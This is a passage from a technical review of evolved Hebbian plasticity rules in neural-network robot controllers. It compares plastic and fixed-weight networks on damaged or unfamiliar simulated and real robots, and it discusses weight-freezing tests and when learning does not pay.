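| Ranking, after then learning grouping | 87.7 | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| Grouping, after first learning ranking | 77.2 | 56.7 | 51.9 |

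The ABCD rule ranked items fairly well, so a control network is not essential for ranking. It trailed AutoHebb by much more when the network had to place a new item or learn two tasks in a row. Tuning may explain part of this gap. The researchers chose the other methods' settings on the ranking task and used them for every task, but gave AutoHebb different learning rates for ranking and grouping. Their ABCD rule also had one set of coefficients per layer, whereas Najarro and Risi's controllers had one per connection. The ABCD rule did receive the feedback as an extra input, so the comparison does not simply test whether feedback helps learning.

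A simplified version of the ranking network shows how feedback affects the weights. It gives each item a number and subtracts one from the other to decide which ranks higher. After a correct answer, $m$ is zero and the weights stay the same. After a wrong answer, $m$ is negative, so the update is anti-Hebbian and weakens the connections that produced the answer. At one learning rate, a single update turns an output of 0.3 into −0.3, which reverses the choice. This rate also keeps the length of the weight vector constant, so the weights cannot grow without limit as they do under Hebb's rule.

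The full network also stopped changing when it had nothing left to learn. When Levine and colleagues showed it the same pair 100 more times after normal training, the control network's signal fell to zero within about 20 trials, and performance on other pairs barely changed. Two gradient-based methods lost much of their accuracy on pairs that shared an item with the repeated one. AutoHebb's training had not included this situation. It also stayed above chance on every inferred pair in rankings of 14 items, which were longer than those in its training, but not in rankings of 20.

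These experiments were small. Most of the networks had hidden layers of 200 units, and meta-training took between 8 and 26 hours on a single graphics processor. The items were random strings of 100 numbers, and no experiment involved a robot or natural images. AutoHebb also requires feedback on whether each answer is right. A walking robot might use its measured speed as feedback, but a classifier in use seldom has anyone to check its answers.

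## Plastic controllers on damaged and unfamiliar robots

Najarro and Risi tested whether their evolved plasticity rules, which receive no reward, could help a robot with an unfamiliar injury. They evolved controllers on two versions of a simulated four-legged robot, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg, then tested the controllers on a third version with a damaged left front leg. For comparison, they used the same evolution strategy to find networks whose weights stayed fixed while the robot walked.

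### A leg injury that was not in training

The table gives the average distance walked over 100 test runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Body | Used in training | Plastic network | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

With the unfamiliar injury, the robot walked more than six times as far under the plastic network as under the fixed one. The injury still reduced the distance to 43% of what the robot covered intact under the plastic network, and to 4% under the fixed network. On the two familiar bodies, the robot walked less far under the plastic network than under the fixed one, by 34% when intact and by 29% with the familiar injury.

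Whether this price is worth paying depends on how often unfamiliar damage occurs. Suppose a robot has the unfamiliar injury in a share $p$ of its runs and is intact in the rest. The plastic network covers more distance on average only if

$$1051(1-p) + 452p > 1604(1-p) + 68p$$

which requires $p$ to be above 0.59. Few robots are damaged that often. But an operator who mainly needs an injured robot to get back for repair might accept slower walking every day in exchange for 452 units instead of 68.

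Najarro and Risi suggest that the plastic network did worse on familiar bodies partly because it starts every lifetime with random weights and needs time to learn. This can explain only a little of the gap. When they stopped the weight updates partway through a lifetime, 30 to 80 steps were enough to reach good weights. Even a robot that stood still for 80 of its 1,000 steps would lose only 8% of its distance. They also suggest that evolution needed longer because it had five times as many parameters to optimise, which seems more likely to account for the rest.

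The researchers counted a controller as successful if it moved the robot steadily away from its starting point by at least 100 units. By this standard, the plastic network succeeded with the unfamiliar injury and the fixed network failed. The standard is low, because the fixed network moved the intact robot 16 times that far. Judged by average distance, both networks would have passed at a threshold of 50 units and failed at 500.

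The figures in the table come from the best solutions for each body in a single evolutionary run. The paper reports three runs in one place and five in another. No run produced a fixed network that passed the threshold with the unfamiliar injury, so the advantage does not depend on one lucky plastic network. But the plastic solutions varied greatly in performance, and an engineer has to choose a controller before the damage happens. The 452 units are therefore an optimistic estimate of what a plastic controller would achieve. Najarro and Risi suspect that reliable results would require training on many bodies with random damage.

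An anonymous reviewer of Najarro and Risi's paper pointed out that the two injured bodies are essentially the same apart from a symmetry. A controller that swapped the signals of the matching legs could walk equally well with either injury. The unfamiliar injury is therefore no harder than the familiar one, and a fixed network with the symmetry built in might get the same benefit without plasticity.

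### A repeat with more bodies

In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) repeated the comparison with new code and four training bodies: intact, damaged on the left, damaged on the right, and with back legs 50% longer than normal. The test body had front legs 50% longer than normal. They also included an LSTM, which has fixed weights but also has memory.

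| Network | Average on the four training bodies | Long front legs (not in training) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1,368 | 202 | 15% |
| LSTM | 1,129 | 314 | 28% |
| Plastic | 938 | 364 | 39% |

The plastic network again did worst on the familiar bodies and best on the unfamiliar one. It walked only 1.8 times as far as the fixed network on the unfamiliar body. Results varied a lot between tests, with standard deviations of 131 units for the plastic network and 174 for the fixed one. The LSTM achieved about two-thirds of the plastic network's gain over the fixed network without changing any weights. The average distances of all three networks would have passed the earlier 100-unit threshold.

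The smaller gap may be due to the wider training or to the different test, and the experiment can't separate the two. Symmetrical injuries can also be very different problems for a network. The fixed network walked 1,891 units with the right leg damaged but only 839 with the left, although it had trained on both injuries.

### Racing and recovery

In Najarro and Risi's other task, networks drove a simulated racing car using camera images. Over 100 randomly generated tracks, the best plastic network scored 872 and the best fixed network scored 711. The plastic network was about level with the published score of 865 for PPO, a widely used gradient-based training method, and below the 914 of a specialised design. The test tracks were new but came from the same generator as the training tracks, so the result is evidence of better performance under familiar conditions, not of robustness to distribution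 shift.

The advantage did not reappear when Palm and colleagues trained networks on several versions of the task, with normal, halved or doubled friction or with a constant sideways push. On the normal version, the fixed network scored 784 and the plastic one 674. The plastic network scored higher in only one of the five conditions, half friction, by 552 to 491. Every type of network performed well on the condition left out of training, so there was little failure for plasticity to prevent.

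Najarro and Risi also disturbed the walking robot during a run, in one test by forcing all its motor outputs to their maximum for 100 steps, which held it in place. After they released the outputs, the robot took around 50 steps to recover. They report this test only for the plastic network, and it is not obvious that plasticity helped. A fixed feedforward network could have resumed its normal responses immediately, because the forced outputs would not have changed its weights.

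The other disturbance is a better argument for plasticity. The researchers set a third of the weights to zero at a single step, and ten steps later the rules had largely restored the earlier pattern. Performance dipped briefly, then recovered. A fixed network would never get its lost weights back, so this kind of plasticity could protect a controller against memory faults. In both tests, though, the robot's body stayed the same. The rules had to restore weights that had worked before, whereas a broken leg may require weights the network has never had.

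### Two real robots

Until 2025, most evidence on plastic walking controllers came from simulation. Leung and colleagues evolved controllers in a simulator and then ran them on real robots without further training. Their six-legged robot, modelled on a dung beetle, has 18 motor-driven joints. The controller receives the joint angles, the tilt and heading of the body, and a signal from each foot touching the ground.

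The experiment compared a plastic network with a feedforward network and an LSTM. The LSTM was sized to have about as many evolved parameters as the plastic network.

| Network | Numbers set by evolution | Numbers that carry over and change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 4,352 | 0 |
| LSTM | 22,686 | 120 (activations) |
| Plastic | 21,760 | 4,352 (weights) |

The plastic, feedforward and LSTM controllers did about equally well in the simulator, with the LSTM slightly ahead. The real robot walked at about 7 cm per second with the fastest plastic controller, but barely moved in 20 seconds with the feedforward and LSTM controllers. With the plastic controller, the robot also started walking when its feet touched the ground and stopped when somebody lifted it.

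Controllers that did equally well in simulation performed very differently on the real robot. Leung and colleagues think the fixed networks relied too heavily on details of the simulated robot, such as its friction and evenly distributed mass. They suggest that the plastic network avoided this because so many of its weights change during use. The experiment does not test that explanation, since the networks also differ in other ways.

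The evidence is still limited. The researchers evolved each type of network five times and tested the three best controllers of each type on the robot. The plastic controller that was fastest on the robot ranked second among plastic controllers in the simulator, so choosing the one with the best simulator score would have missed it.

Leung and colleagues also trained all three networks without domain randomization, the common practice of varying properties such as friction and mass during training to prepare a controller for the move from simulation to a real robot. They left it out to test whether plasticity could work without it. The comparison therefore shows that plasticity can replace some of the benefit of randomization, but not that it beats a fixed network trained with randomization. The researchers suggest combining plasticity and randomization in future work.

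The researchers also did not compare against a controller trained by gradient steps. They explain that they designed their reward for an evolution strategy, and that rewards designed for one kind of training often work badly with another. This is reasonable, but the missing comparison matters because in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, a larger network trained with PPO clearly beat the plastic ones on two of four tasks with undamaged simulated robots.

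The second robot was modelled on a gecko and had four legs and 16 joints. Its plastic controller had been trained only on flat ground with an intact body.

| Condition | Approximate speed (cm per second) |
|---|---|
| Flat ground, intact | 12 |
| Uneven wooden blocks, intact | 6 |
| Left front leg locked | 5 |
| Right hind leg locked | 5 |
| Both front legs locked | 4 |

The robot kept walking in every condition, even with half its legs locked. Locking one leg slowed it by about 7 cm per second, and locking a second slowed it by only about 1 cm per second more. Two levels of damage are too few to establish how speed declines as more legs are locked.

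Leung and colleagues did not test a fixed-weight network on the gecko robot, so we cannot tell from these speeds how much plasticity contributed. A robot that repeated its normal gait with three legs still moving might also have made some progress. The weights varied more on the wooden blocks than on flat ground, but a plastic network's weights respond to any change in its activity, whether or not the response is useful.

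### Wheeled robots and the early evidence

*Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (Floreano and Urzelai, 2000) reported similar benefits two decades earlier. Floreano and Urzelai evolved plasticity rules for Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot. The robot had to drive to one side of an arena to switch on a lamp, then drive to the other side and stay under the lamp. Its score was the share of 500 steps that it spent under the lit lamp.

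The network had 12 neurons and 144 connections. Evolution gave each neuron one of four Hebbian rules and a learning rate, and both applied to all its incoming connections. Each weight started at a small random value and stayed between 0 and 1. The best plastic controllers scored about 0.6 and the best fixed ones about 0.5, so in this experiment plasticity did not lower performance under familiar conditions. The fixed controllers may have scored lower because evolution had to set 720 bits to specify each one, compared with 60 for a plastic controller, which made good fixed controllers harder to find.

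In the companion paper *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, Urzelai and Floreano (2001) tested the best controllers from ten evolutionary runs under four kinds of change that were not in training. The plastic controllers lost significantly less performance than the fixed ones in all four.

Changing the walls from white to grey or black made them reflect less infrared light, so the robot detected them later. Plastic controllers could still complete the task, with somewhat lower scores, but no fixed controller could. When the researchers moved the lamp and its switch to random places, plastic controllers lost about 25% of their score and fixed ones about 65%. Plastic controllers also transferred better from the simulator to the real Khepera robot, where fixed ones often got stuck against walls or failed to approach the lamp.

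The last change was to a different robot, the much larger Koala, which has six wheels and longer-range infrared sensors. In Floreano and Urzelai's example, a plastic controller averaged 0.322 on this robot and a fixed one averaged 0.071.

Urzelai and Floreano's experiments are in some ways better evidence than the later walking experiments, because they included ten independent runs and four kinds of change. The fixed network was also recurrent, so it had some memory. However, a wheeled robot with a 12-neuron network is very different from a walking robot, and Urzelai and Floreano avoided the word "learning" because they had no evidence that their robots acquired new skills. Some abilities disappeared once the robot no longer needed them. For example, after the robot switched on the lamp, it was no longer attracted to the stripe that marked the switch.

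### Other simulated tests

Later work used more complex rules and hardware, but not always harder tests. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Self-Modifying Neural Networks*, Schmidgall (2020) tested neuromodulated plasticity on a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. The simulator disabled a random leg at the start of every session. Plastic networks trained by an evolution strategy outperformed fixed networks trained the same way and both kinds of network trained with PPO. The evolution strategy also trained a plastic network faster, in about 215 minutes compared with 969 for PPO.

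Schmidgall shows the scores only in a graph. The disabled leg was part of the ordinary task, and the paper does not describe any injury as absent from training, so the scores measure how well the controller copes with a familiar range of injuries, not with unfamiliar damage.

*FireFly-P* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a plastic *spiking* network as the controller. Its units send brief pulses instead of continuous signals. Each unit keeps a fading record of its recent pulses, and a four-term rule like the ABCD rule uses these records to change the weights. The researchers trained a four-legged robot to walk in eight directions and tested it in 72 others. They did the same with running speeds for HalfCheetah, and trained a robot arm to reach random positions. In all three tasks, the plastic networks did better than spiking networks with directly trained weights, which often settled into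 trivial behaviour.

These shifts are mild. The robot's body did not change, and if the eight training directions were evenly spaced, every new direction was within 22.5 degrees of one of them. The paper gives the results as curves without a table of scores. It mentions leg failure as a possible use but reports no test of it. It does show that computing time need not be an obstacle, since a small, low-power chip calculated the network's output and updated its weights in 8 microseconds. A faster chip would not shorten the time a falling robot must wait for sensor readings that show the right correction.

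A plasticity rule also has to suit the particular network. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) tested 513 networks on Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum that a motor must swing upwards. At step 50 of each run, the mass of the lower part doubled. With the best settings for each network, plasticity helped between 87% and 96% of the networks, depending on how good they were initially. But no single setting improved the average network. The high percentages probably overstate the benefit, because choosing the best of many settings after seeing the results also selects some improvements that are due to luck.

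### Performance at different severities

Most of these experiments tested one or two strengths of each change, too few to distinguish gradual decline from abrupt failure. If a fixed network scores 68 with a damaged leg, its score may fall steadily as the damage increases or drop suddenly at a particular level of damage.

Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, come closest to measuring how performance changes across the full range of severity. They trained controllers only on the standard four-legged robot, then tested them on 30 bodies with altered leg lengths at five levels of severity. They expected fewer plasticity rules to be less specialised for one body, so they repeatedly merged similar rules during evolution until 384 covered all 12,288 connections. This cut the number of evolved parameters from 61,440 to 1,920.

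| Network | Standard body | Average on unfamiliar bodies | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 3,513 | 2,095 | 60% |
| Plastic, one rule per connection | 2,528 | 2,173 | 86% |
| Plastic, 384 shared rules | 2,516 | 2,267 | 90% |

The plastic networks declined more gently than the fixed ones as severity increased, and they did better on the worst bodies. But much of the difference in the share of their score they kept comes from their lower starting point. With one rule per connection, plasticity lowered the score on the standard body by 985 points and raised the average on unfamiliar bodies by only 78. Shared rules raised that average by 172. Fixed networks trained with noise added to their inputs averaged 2,256 on the unfamiliar bodies, almost the same as the best plastic networks, so plasticity was not the only way to get this robustness.

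Merging rules does not work reliably either. When Palm and colleagues tried to evolve a small set of shared rules while also deciding which connections would use them, the robots hardly moved. Pedersen and Risi avoided this problem by starting with a separate rule for every connection.

In the studies that report figures for changes outside training, plastic controllers consistently kept a larger share of their normal performance than plain fixed ones. This is probably not chance, since the robots and changes were varied. The gain in absolute performance varied much more, from over sixfold for the damaged leg to a few percent for the altered leg lengths. In the simulated walking tests, fixed networks with a memory or noisy training recovered most of the advantage.

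The tests also leave out the situation in which abrupt failure is most dangerous. All the robots tested with damage or on a real floor had wheels or at least four legs, so they could usually stand still or stumble while their networks' weights settled. A robot that balances on two legs could fall during the 30 to 80 steps that Najarro and Risi's network needs. In their leg-damage test, the leg was damaged from the first step, so the network's weights developed from random values on the damaged body. If a leg broke mid-stride, the network would have weights suited to the undamaged body and much less time to change them.

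## Whether plastic weights really adapt to the change

A plastic controller can outperform a fixed one on a damaged robot even if its weight changes have nothing to do with the damage. The weights also change at every step on an intact robot, and those changes may just help generate the movement. To find out, researchers can freeze the weights partway through a run and see whether the robot keeps moving, or they can hold the weights fixed until the body or the physics changes and only then switch plasticity on.

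### Freezing the weights

Ferigo, Iacca and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Hebbian Learning Rules in Voxel-based Soft Robots*, argued that whatever a robot has truly learned should remain after learning stops. They evolved ABCD rules for two simulated soft robots, one with two legs and one shaped like a worm, built from elastic blocks that expand and contract. All the weights started at zero. Every second during a 60-second run, the researchers froze a copy of the weights and measured how fast the robot moved with it over new hilly ground. The worm reached a steady speed with weights copied after about 5 seconds, and the two-legged robot with weights copied after 10 to 20 seconds.

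The result reversed when the researchers kept the weights small by dividing each unit's incoming weights by the length of their vector. These robots moved at least as well as before while the updates were running, but hardly moved at all once the researchers froze the weights, no matter when they did so. Ferigo and colleagues concluded that the robots with unbounded weights had learned to move, while for the robots with normalized weights, the weight changes were themselves part of the gait.

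Unbounded weights may make the freezing test too easy to pass, though. Some grew into the hundreds. If a weight grows steadily from 0 to 500 over 60 seconds, each 1.5-second gait cycle adds 12.5, which is 15% of the weight's value after 10 seconds but only 2.5% by the end of the run. Many units were also saturated near −1 or +1, where changes of this size make little difference, so freezing the weights would barely alter the network's behaviour.

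Ferigo and colleagues also tested damage during a run, giving each block a 50% chance of breaking after 30 seconds. The plastic controllers moved significantly faster than fixed ones with both bodies and all three sets of sensors. Training had included random breakages, so only the particular pattern of broken blocks was new. The researchers did not report a freezing test after the damage, which could have shown whether the weights had adapted to the broken body.

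### Weights that oscillate and weights that settle

A *fixed point* is a state that a system stays in once it gets there. Under Oja's rule with a constant input, the weight settles at a fixed point of 1 and returns there after a small disturbance. A *limit cycle* is a loop of states that a system repeats and returns to after a small disturbance, like a steady walking gait. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* shows that plastic weights can settle into either, depending on how often they change and which signals drive the changes.

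A weight on a limit cycle can drive a movement directly. For example, a unit with a constant input of 1 might swing a leg forwards when its output is +1 and backwards when its output is −1. The leg swings as the weight alternates between +1 and −1, but freezing the weight at +1 keeps the leg forward. The weight acts as a rhythm generator, so no fixed value of it can produce the gait.

The main experiments used networks with 16 hidden units on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, which takes 20 control steps per second. Each connection had its own ABCD rule, and every update ended by dividing each layer's weights by the largest one. When the rule updated the weights at every step, they oscillated in time with the motor commands, mainly at about 4 and 8 cycles per second. Pausing the updates left the robot unable to move. In another version, the rule updated the weights only every fourth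 step and used activities averaged over the last ten steps. These weights changed a lot at first and then hardly at all, and pausing the updates had little effect.

The averaging helps because it removes the rhythm of the gait. At 20 steps per second, a rhythm of 4 cycles per second repeats every five steps, so a ten-step average covers two whole cycles and the rhythm cancels out. The rule then receives nearly constant signals and makes nearly the same update each time. Suppose a layer has weights of 1 and 0.5, and every update adds 0.1 to the first and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Each division by the largest weight returns the first weight to 1, while the second moves closer to −1 with every update. When the weights are 1 and −1, the update changes them to 1.1 and −1.1, and the division restores 1 and −1.

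Slower, averaged updates also gave the best plastic score on HalfCheetah. The evolved networks in the table had about the same number of evolved parameters, and their scores are averages over 16 runs. The GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM.

| Controller | HalfCheetah score |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, evolved | 3,497 |
| GRU with fixed weights, evolved | 4,455 |
| Plastic, without dividing by the largest weight | 3,370 |
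| Plastic, updated at every step | 6,385 |
| Plastic, slower updates from averaged activity | 7,394 |
| Small fixed network trained with PPO | 3,723 |
| Larger fixed network trained with PPO | 9,645 |

Slower updates did not always do better. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, the slower version scored 4,047, compared with 4,533 for updates at every step and 4,311 for an evolved fixed network. More importantly, the robot's body was the same in every run, so the networks had no change to adapt to. The plastic networks' high HalfCheetah scores therefore show that changing weights can make a small network a better controller, but they do not show that such a network can cope with damage.

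Whether the weights settled depended strongly on timing. Without averaging, they settled in 21% of runs with 20 updates per second, 64% with 5 and 99.9% with 1. Averaging over 20 steps raised the share at 20 updates per second to 93%. Very slow updates lowered the scores, but averaging over at least four steps made the drop smaller.

These percentages come from a loose criterion. A run counted as settled if the average weight change after the first 5% of the run was less than 90% of the average during that first 5%, so weights still changing at 80% of their initial rate would pass. The freezing test is more convincing, but the researchers report it only for the best controller of each kind.

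### Settled weights can still ignore the surroundings

If a controller still works after its weights are frozen, the weights have reached usable values, but they don't necessarily contain any information about the robot's current situation. The slower version of the rule moved five different sets of random starting weights to the same small region of weight space, rebuilding each time the one controller it had evolved to build.

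Another test supports this reading. The researchers evolved separate rules for running at 2, 4 and 6 metres per second, then switched rules twice during a run. Each time, the weights moved to a different fixed point. The information about the required speed came from the rules' coefficients, and the researchers decided when to change them.

They also placed a 50 kg hanging pendulum, which had not been there in training, in the robot's path. The collision at about 19 seconds interrupted the robot's running, and the weights changed rapidly for a short time. The robot then recovered and the weights returned to almost exactly their earlier values, which makes sense because the robot's body had not changed. But the researchers did not test the collision with frozen weights, so the robot might have recovered just as well without the weight changes.

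On a more realistic robot, a simulated version of the commercial four-legged Unitree Go1, slowing and averaging the updates did not always bring the weights to a fixed point. Of 30 controllers evolved with updates at every step, 22 walked steadily, and the weights of all 22 oscillated. Of 30 evolved with slower updates, 25 walked steadily, but the weights settled in only 9 of those, by a stricter criterion than before. Leung and colleagues also found a limit cycle in the weights of their walking robot, and the weights of Najarro and Risi's four-legged robot followed an oscillating path, so the oscillation is not unique to HalfCheetah.

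### Leg damage against PPO

The study's last experiment tested lasting damage. The researchers trained controllers on a four-legged robot in three conditions: intact, with the front right shin shortened, and with the front left shin shortened. They then tested the controllers with either rear shin shortened. This is a better test than Najarro and Risi's, in which the unfamiliar injury mirrored the familiar one. Swapping front and rear legs also reverses the direction of walking, so a controller cannot mirror its gait and still go forwards.

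PPO clearly outperformed the plastic networks on the three familiar bodies. The plastic networks scored higher on the two unfamiliar bodies, and their scores varied less from body to body. PPO trained for 1 billion simulated steps, compared with 6 billion for the plastic networks, but it gets more information from each step because it uses gradients.

The comparison changes both the training method and whether the weights are plastic. An evolution strategy tests many slightly altered copies of a controller, which might favour robust controllers even without plasticity. Evolving a network with fixed weights on the same three bodies would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers did not do so in this experiment. They also report the scores only in a graph.

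The weights oscillated in every plastic run, including those with slower, averaged updates. The two versions did about equally well, so the one that had kept working with frozen weights on HalfCheetah had no advantage on damaged bodies. The researchers suggest that the oscillation itself may help with unfamiliar bodies. This could work through timing. If a shorter leg reaches the ground at a different moment, the sensor signals change and may shift the rhythm of the weights, much as they could shift the rhythm of a recurrent network's activations. The robot would then cope better without storing anything about its leg that would remain once the weights were frozen.

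### Switching plasticity on after the change

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* reports a much larger experiment on a much simpler task. In CartPole, a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright and scores one point for each step it succeeds, up to 500. The researchers grew 50,000 recurrent networks, each from a random set of 54 numbers that controlled how simulated chemicals made cells divide and connect. About 95% of the networks scored below 200, and plasticity rarely helped them much. The most informative group is the 256 networks that scored between 350 and 450 with fixed weights, which the researchers call High-mid.

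Every connection in a network followed Hebb's rule with weight decay, using the same learning rate $\eta$ and decay rate $\lambda$. A negative $\eta$ makes the rule anti-Hebbian. The researchers tried 75 combinations of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ on each network. When each network used its own best setting, plasticity improved 93% of the High-mid networks, and the average gain was 60.6 steps. With a single setting for the whole group, the average gain fell by 86%, to about 8 steps.

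Anti-Hebbian rules worked better than Hebbian ones for networks that were competent but imperfect. The difference was 0.53 to 0.64 standard deviations, and it was larger in randomly wired networks of the same sizes, though only 65 of those were competent. Networks that did best with a Hebbian rule had weight changes 2.6 times as large, which fits the idea that anti-Hebbian rules work by preventing runaway growth. All the starting weights were positive in both kinds of network, so the result might not hold where some weights start negative. The result also depends on the task, since on Acrobot, the two-part pendulum, evolution produced values of $\eta$ near zero, with no clear tendency toward either sign.

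To test adaptation, the researchers made the pole ten times heavier or roughly doubled gravity at step 200, without any signal to the network. They then repeated the test with plasticity off until the change and on afterwards, which kept 66% to 69% of the benefit of having it on throughout. Among the High-mid networks, 84% to 86% still improved, by an average of 53.9 steps with the heavy pole and 59.9 with stronger gravity.

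The researchers call this pure adaptation within a lifetime. Plasticity helped after the physics changed, but it also helped when nothing changed, so adaptation should produce a larger benefit after the change. With doubled gravity, the benefit to competent networks was 8.8 to 18.7 steps larger than under constant physics, which is evidence of some adaptation. With the heavy pole, the extra benefit was close to zero, so plasticity may simply have made the controllers steadier, whatever the weight of the pole.

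With the heavy pole, the researchers also varied when the change happened. The benefit of plasticity rose from 6.1 steps when 100 steps remained to 74.2 when 400 remained, which they take as further evidence of adaptation. But a fixed improvement would produce nearly the same figures. If a network has a 0.2% chance of dropping the pole at each step, and plasticity immediately cuts this to 0.07% without further learning, the network gains about 6 steps on average over 100 steps and about 73 over 400. The gain grows because each avoided fall saves more steps when more remain.

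### Settings chosen with hindsight

All these gains use the setting that turned out best for each network. On ordinary CartPole, luck in choosing the setting accounts for only a small part of the gains. When the researchers chose settings on half the episodes and scored them on the other half, 74% to 92% of the advantage remained. But an engineer would still have to try many settings on each network, and could do this for an unforeseen change in physics only after it happened, when a real robot might already have fallen.

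A bad plasticity setting can seriously harm a network's performance. The study reports a harm rate of 42% for the High-mid group but does not define the term. It probably means that 42% of the tested combinations of network and setting lowered the score. It cannot mean that plasticity harmed 42% of the networks at their best settings, because 93% of the networks improved at those settings. With the worst settings, Hebbian without decay, competent networks lost 85 to 120 steps on average. A decay of 0.01 reduced the harm rate by a factor of 3 to 8 and lowered the best-case benefit only slightly.

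Evolution could in principle find a suitable setting for each network, so the researchers evolved $\eta$ and $\lambda$ together with the networks. They ran this search 30 times on each task and compared it with evolving networks without plasticity. On CartPole, both methods produced perfect controllers within two generations. Even so, 21 of the 30 searches with plasticity ended with an anti-Hebbian rule.

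On Acrobot, evolving the rule did not improve fitness. When the lower part of the pendulum doubled in mass mid-run, the median fitness was 0.775 with evolved plasticity and 0.786 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The search also took longer with plasticity, reaching a good solution in a median of 10 generations instead of 3. Evolution had found networks whose fixed structure could already cope with the heavier pendulum.

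### When not learning is the best strategy

This outcome resembles a prediction in *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020), which asks when training should produce a learner at all. In its simplest model, an agent chooses between two options $T$ times in its lifetime. The safe option always gives a reward of 0. The risky option has an average reward $\mu$, which is fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, following a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$. Individual rewards vary randomly around $\mu$, so the agent may need many tries to estimate it.

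The agent can always take the safe option, or it can try the risky one for a while and then decide. If payoffs have no random variation, a single try reveals $\mu$. That try costs 1 on average, and the expected total payoff is

$$-1 + (T-1)\,E[\max(\mu, 0)]$$

since the agent keeps the risky option only if $\mu$ is positive. Learning is worthwhile when this total is above zero.

| Spread of the risky option, $\sigma_p$ | Lifetimes in which the risky option is better | Shortest lifetime in which learning pays |
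|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 237 choices |
| 1 | 16% | 14 choices |
| 2 | 31% | 4 choices |

Random variation makes learning take more tries, so the agent loses more before it can benefit. If the agent needed ten tries to find out $\mu$ when $\sigma_p$ is 1, learning would be worthwhile only in lifetimes of at least 131 choices, up from 14. With 100 choices, the best strategy would be never to try the risky option, although that option is better in 16% of lifetimes. A fixed response can therefore be optimal even where learning would eventually help, because the lifetime ends before the gains make up for the losses from the early tries.

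Lange and Sprekeler found the same sharp division in trained LSTMs, which learn through their activations. Away from the boundary, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting point all adopted similar strategies. Near the boundary, some never tried the risky option while others explored and learned, so training runs with the same settings can produce controllers that differ in whether they adapt.

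In a small maze, agents' strategy also depended on the lifetime used in training. Agents with short lifetimes repeatedly walked to a small reward in a known place, while agents with longer lifetimes searched for larger rewards in varying places. Agents did worse with lifetimes shorter or longer than the one used in training. A rule evolved over 1,000 steps may likewise work poorly in the eight steps before a fall or over a day of walking.

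The model also helps explain the HalfCheetah results. When every training run has the same body and the same ground, there is nothing to learn about either, so a rule that detects changes gives no evolutionary advantage. Varied training makes such a rule useful, but only if the controller has enough time to benefit from it. Lange and Sprekeler point out that an engineer who wants a robot to adapt quickly, to prevent damage, has to train it over short lifetimes, which favour fixed responses.

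### What would count as proof

The best evidence would come from running the same plastic controller on an intact robot and a damaged one, freezing the weights from both runs, and testing each set on both bodies. If the weights have adapted to the damage, the damaged robot's weights should control the damaged body better than the intact robot's weights do. If both sets control it equally well, plasticity has only built a general-purpose controller.

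Freezing the weights stops the gait in controllers whose weights oscillate, so exchanging frozen weights would not work for them. Researchers could instead record the weights during a run on the intact robot and replay them on the damaged one, in time with its steps. If the damaged robot walked as well with the replay as with live updates, its weight changes were not a response to the damage. If it walked worse even though the replay stayed in time, the live updates were using information from the damaged body.

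The damage should occur during the run and be of a kind absent from training, and the researchers should fix the plasticity rule's settings beforehand. They would also need two control runs. In one, the weights freeze at the moment of damage, to check whether the robot recovers without further weight changes. In the other, plasticity switches on at the same moment but the robot is undamaged, to measure how much plasticity helps without damage. They should also test a recurrent network with fixed weights under the same damage, because its activations may adapt just as well.

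## Adapting to change with fixed weights

Even a single recurrent unit can change a robot's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Suppose it receives its own previous output as well as an input $x_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + x_t)$$

If the unit is at 0.96 and the input is zero, it stays there. A single input of −3 takes it to −0.79, and it then settles at −0.96 after the input returns to zero. The weight stays at 2 throughout. If a robot collects food only while this unit is positive, one such pain signal is enough to make the robot stop collecting.

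### Food or poison

Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and without Adaptive Synapses*, tested whether a robot needs plasticity to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings. They evolved neural network controllers for a simulated wheeled robot in a field with eight items, which were either all food or all poison. The robot had to eat an item to find out whether they were food or poison. Eating triggered a brief pleasure or pain signal, after which the robot had to keep eating or stop. Some networks had fixed weights, and others could change theirs by evolved Hebbian rules. Both kinds could have recurrent connections.

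All five evolutionary runs with fixed weights solved the task within 350 generations, so the task did not require plastic synapses. Three of the five runs with plasticity solved it within 500 generations. This is weak evidence that fixed weights are more reliable. If two of the ten runs failed at random, both failures would be in the plastic group 22% of the time.

In a typical fixed network, the output unit for turning left stayed active through a connection to itself. The pain signal switched it off for a while, so the robot turned away from the food and drove to a wall. This still worked, though less accurately, after the researchers removed all the hidden units. In a typical plastic network, 16 connections changed in opposite directions depending on whether the robot had eaten food or poison. Stanley and colleagues think that evolution did not find the simpler solution in plastic networks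 because their changing weights made it unreliable. They also suggest that such network-wide changes might help in harder tasks. The foraging robot had to remember only one fact, and both possibilities had occurred during its evolution.

### Inferring the physics from recent motion

A damaged robot has to work out how its body now responds to commands. In the earlier example of the leaning robot, let $g$ be the strength of the motors:

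$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + g\,u_t$$

The trained response, $u = -0.7x$, halves the lean at every step when $g = 1$. If $g$ drops to 0.2, the same response lets the lean grow by 6% per step. However, a controller that remembers its last lean and its last push can calculate the motor strength and correct for it:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{x_{t+1} - 1.2\,x_t}{u_t}, \qquad u_{t+1} = -\frac{0.7\,x_{t+1}}{\hat{g}}$$

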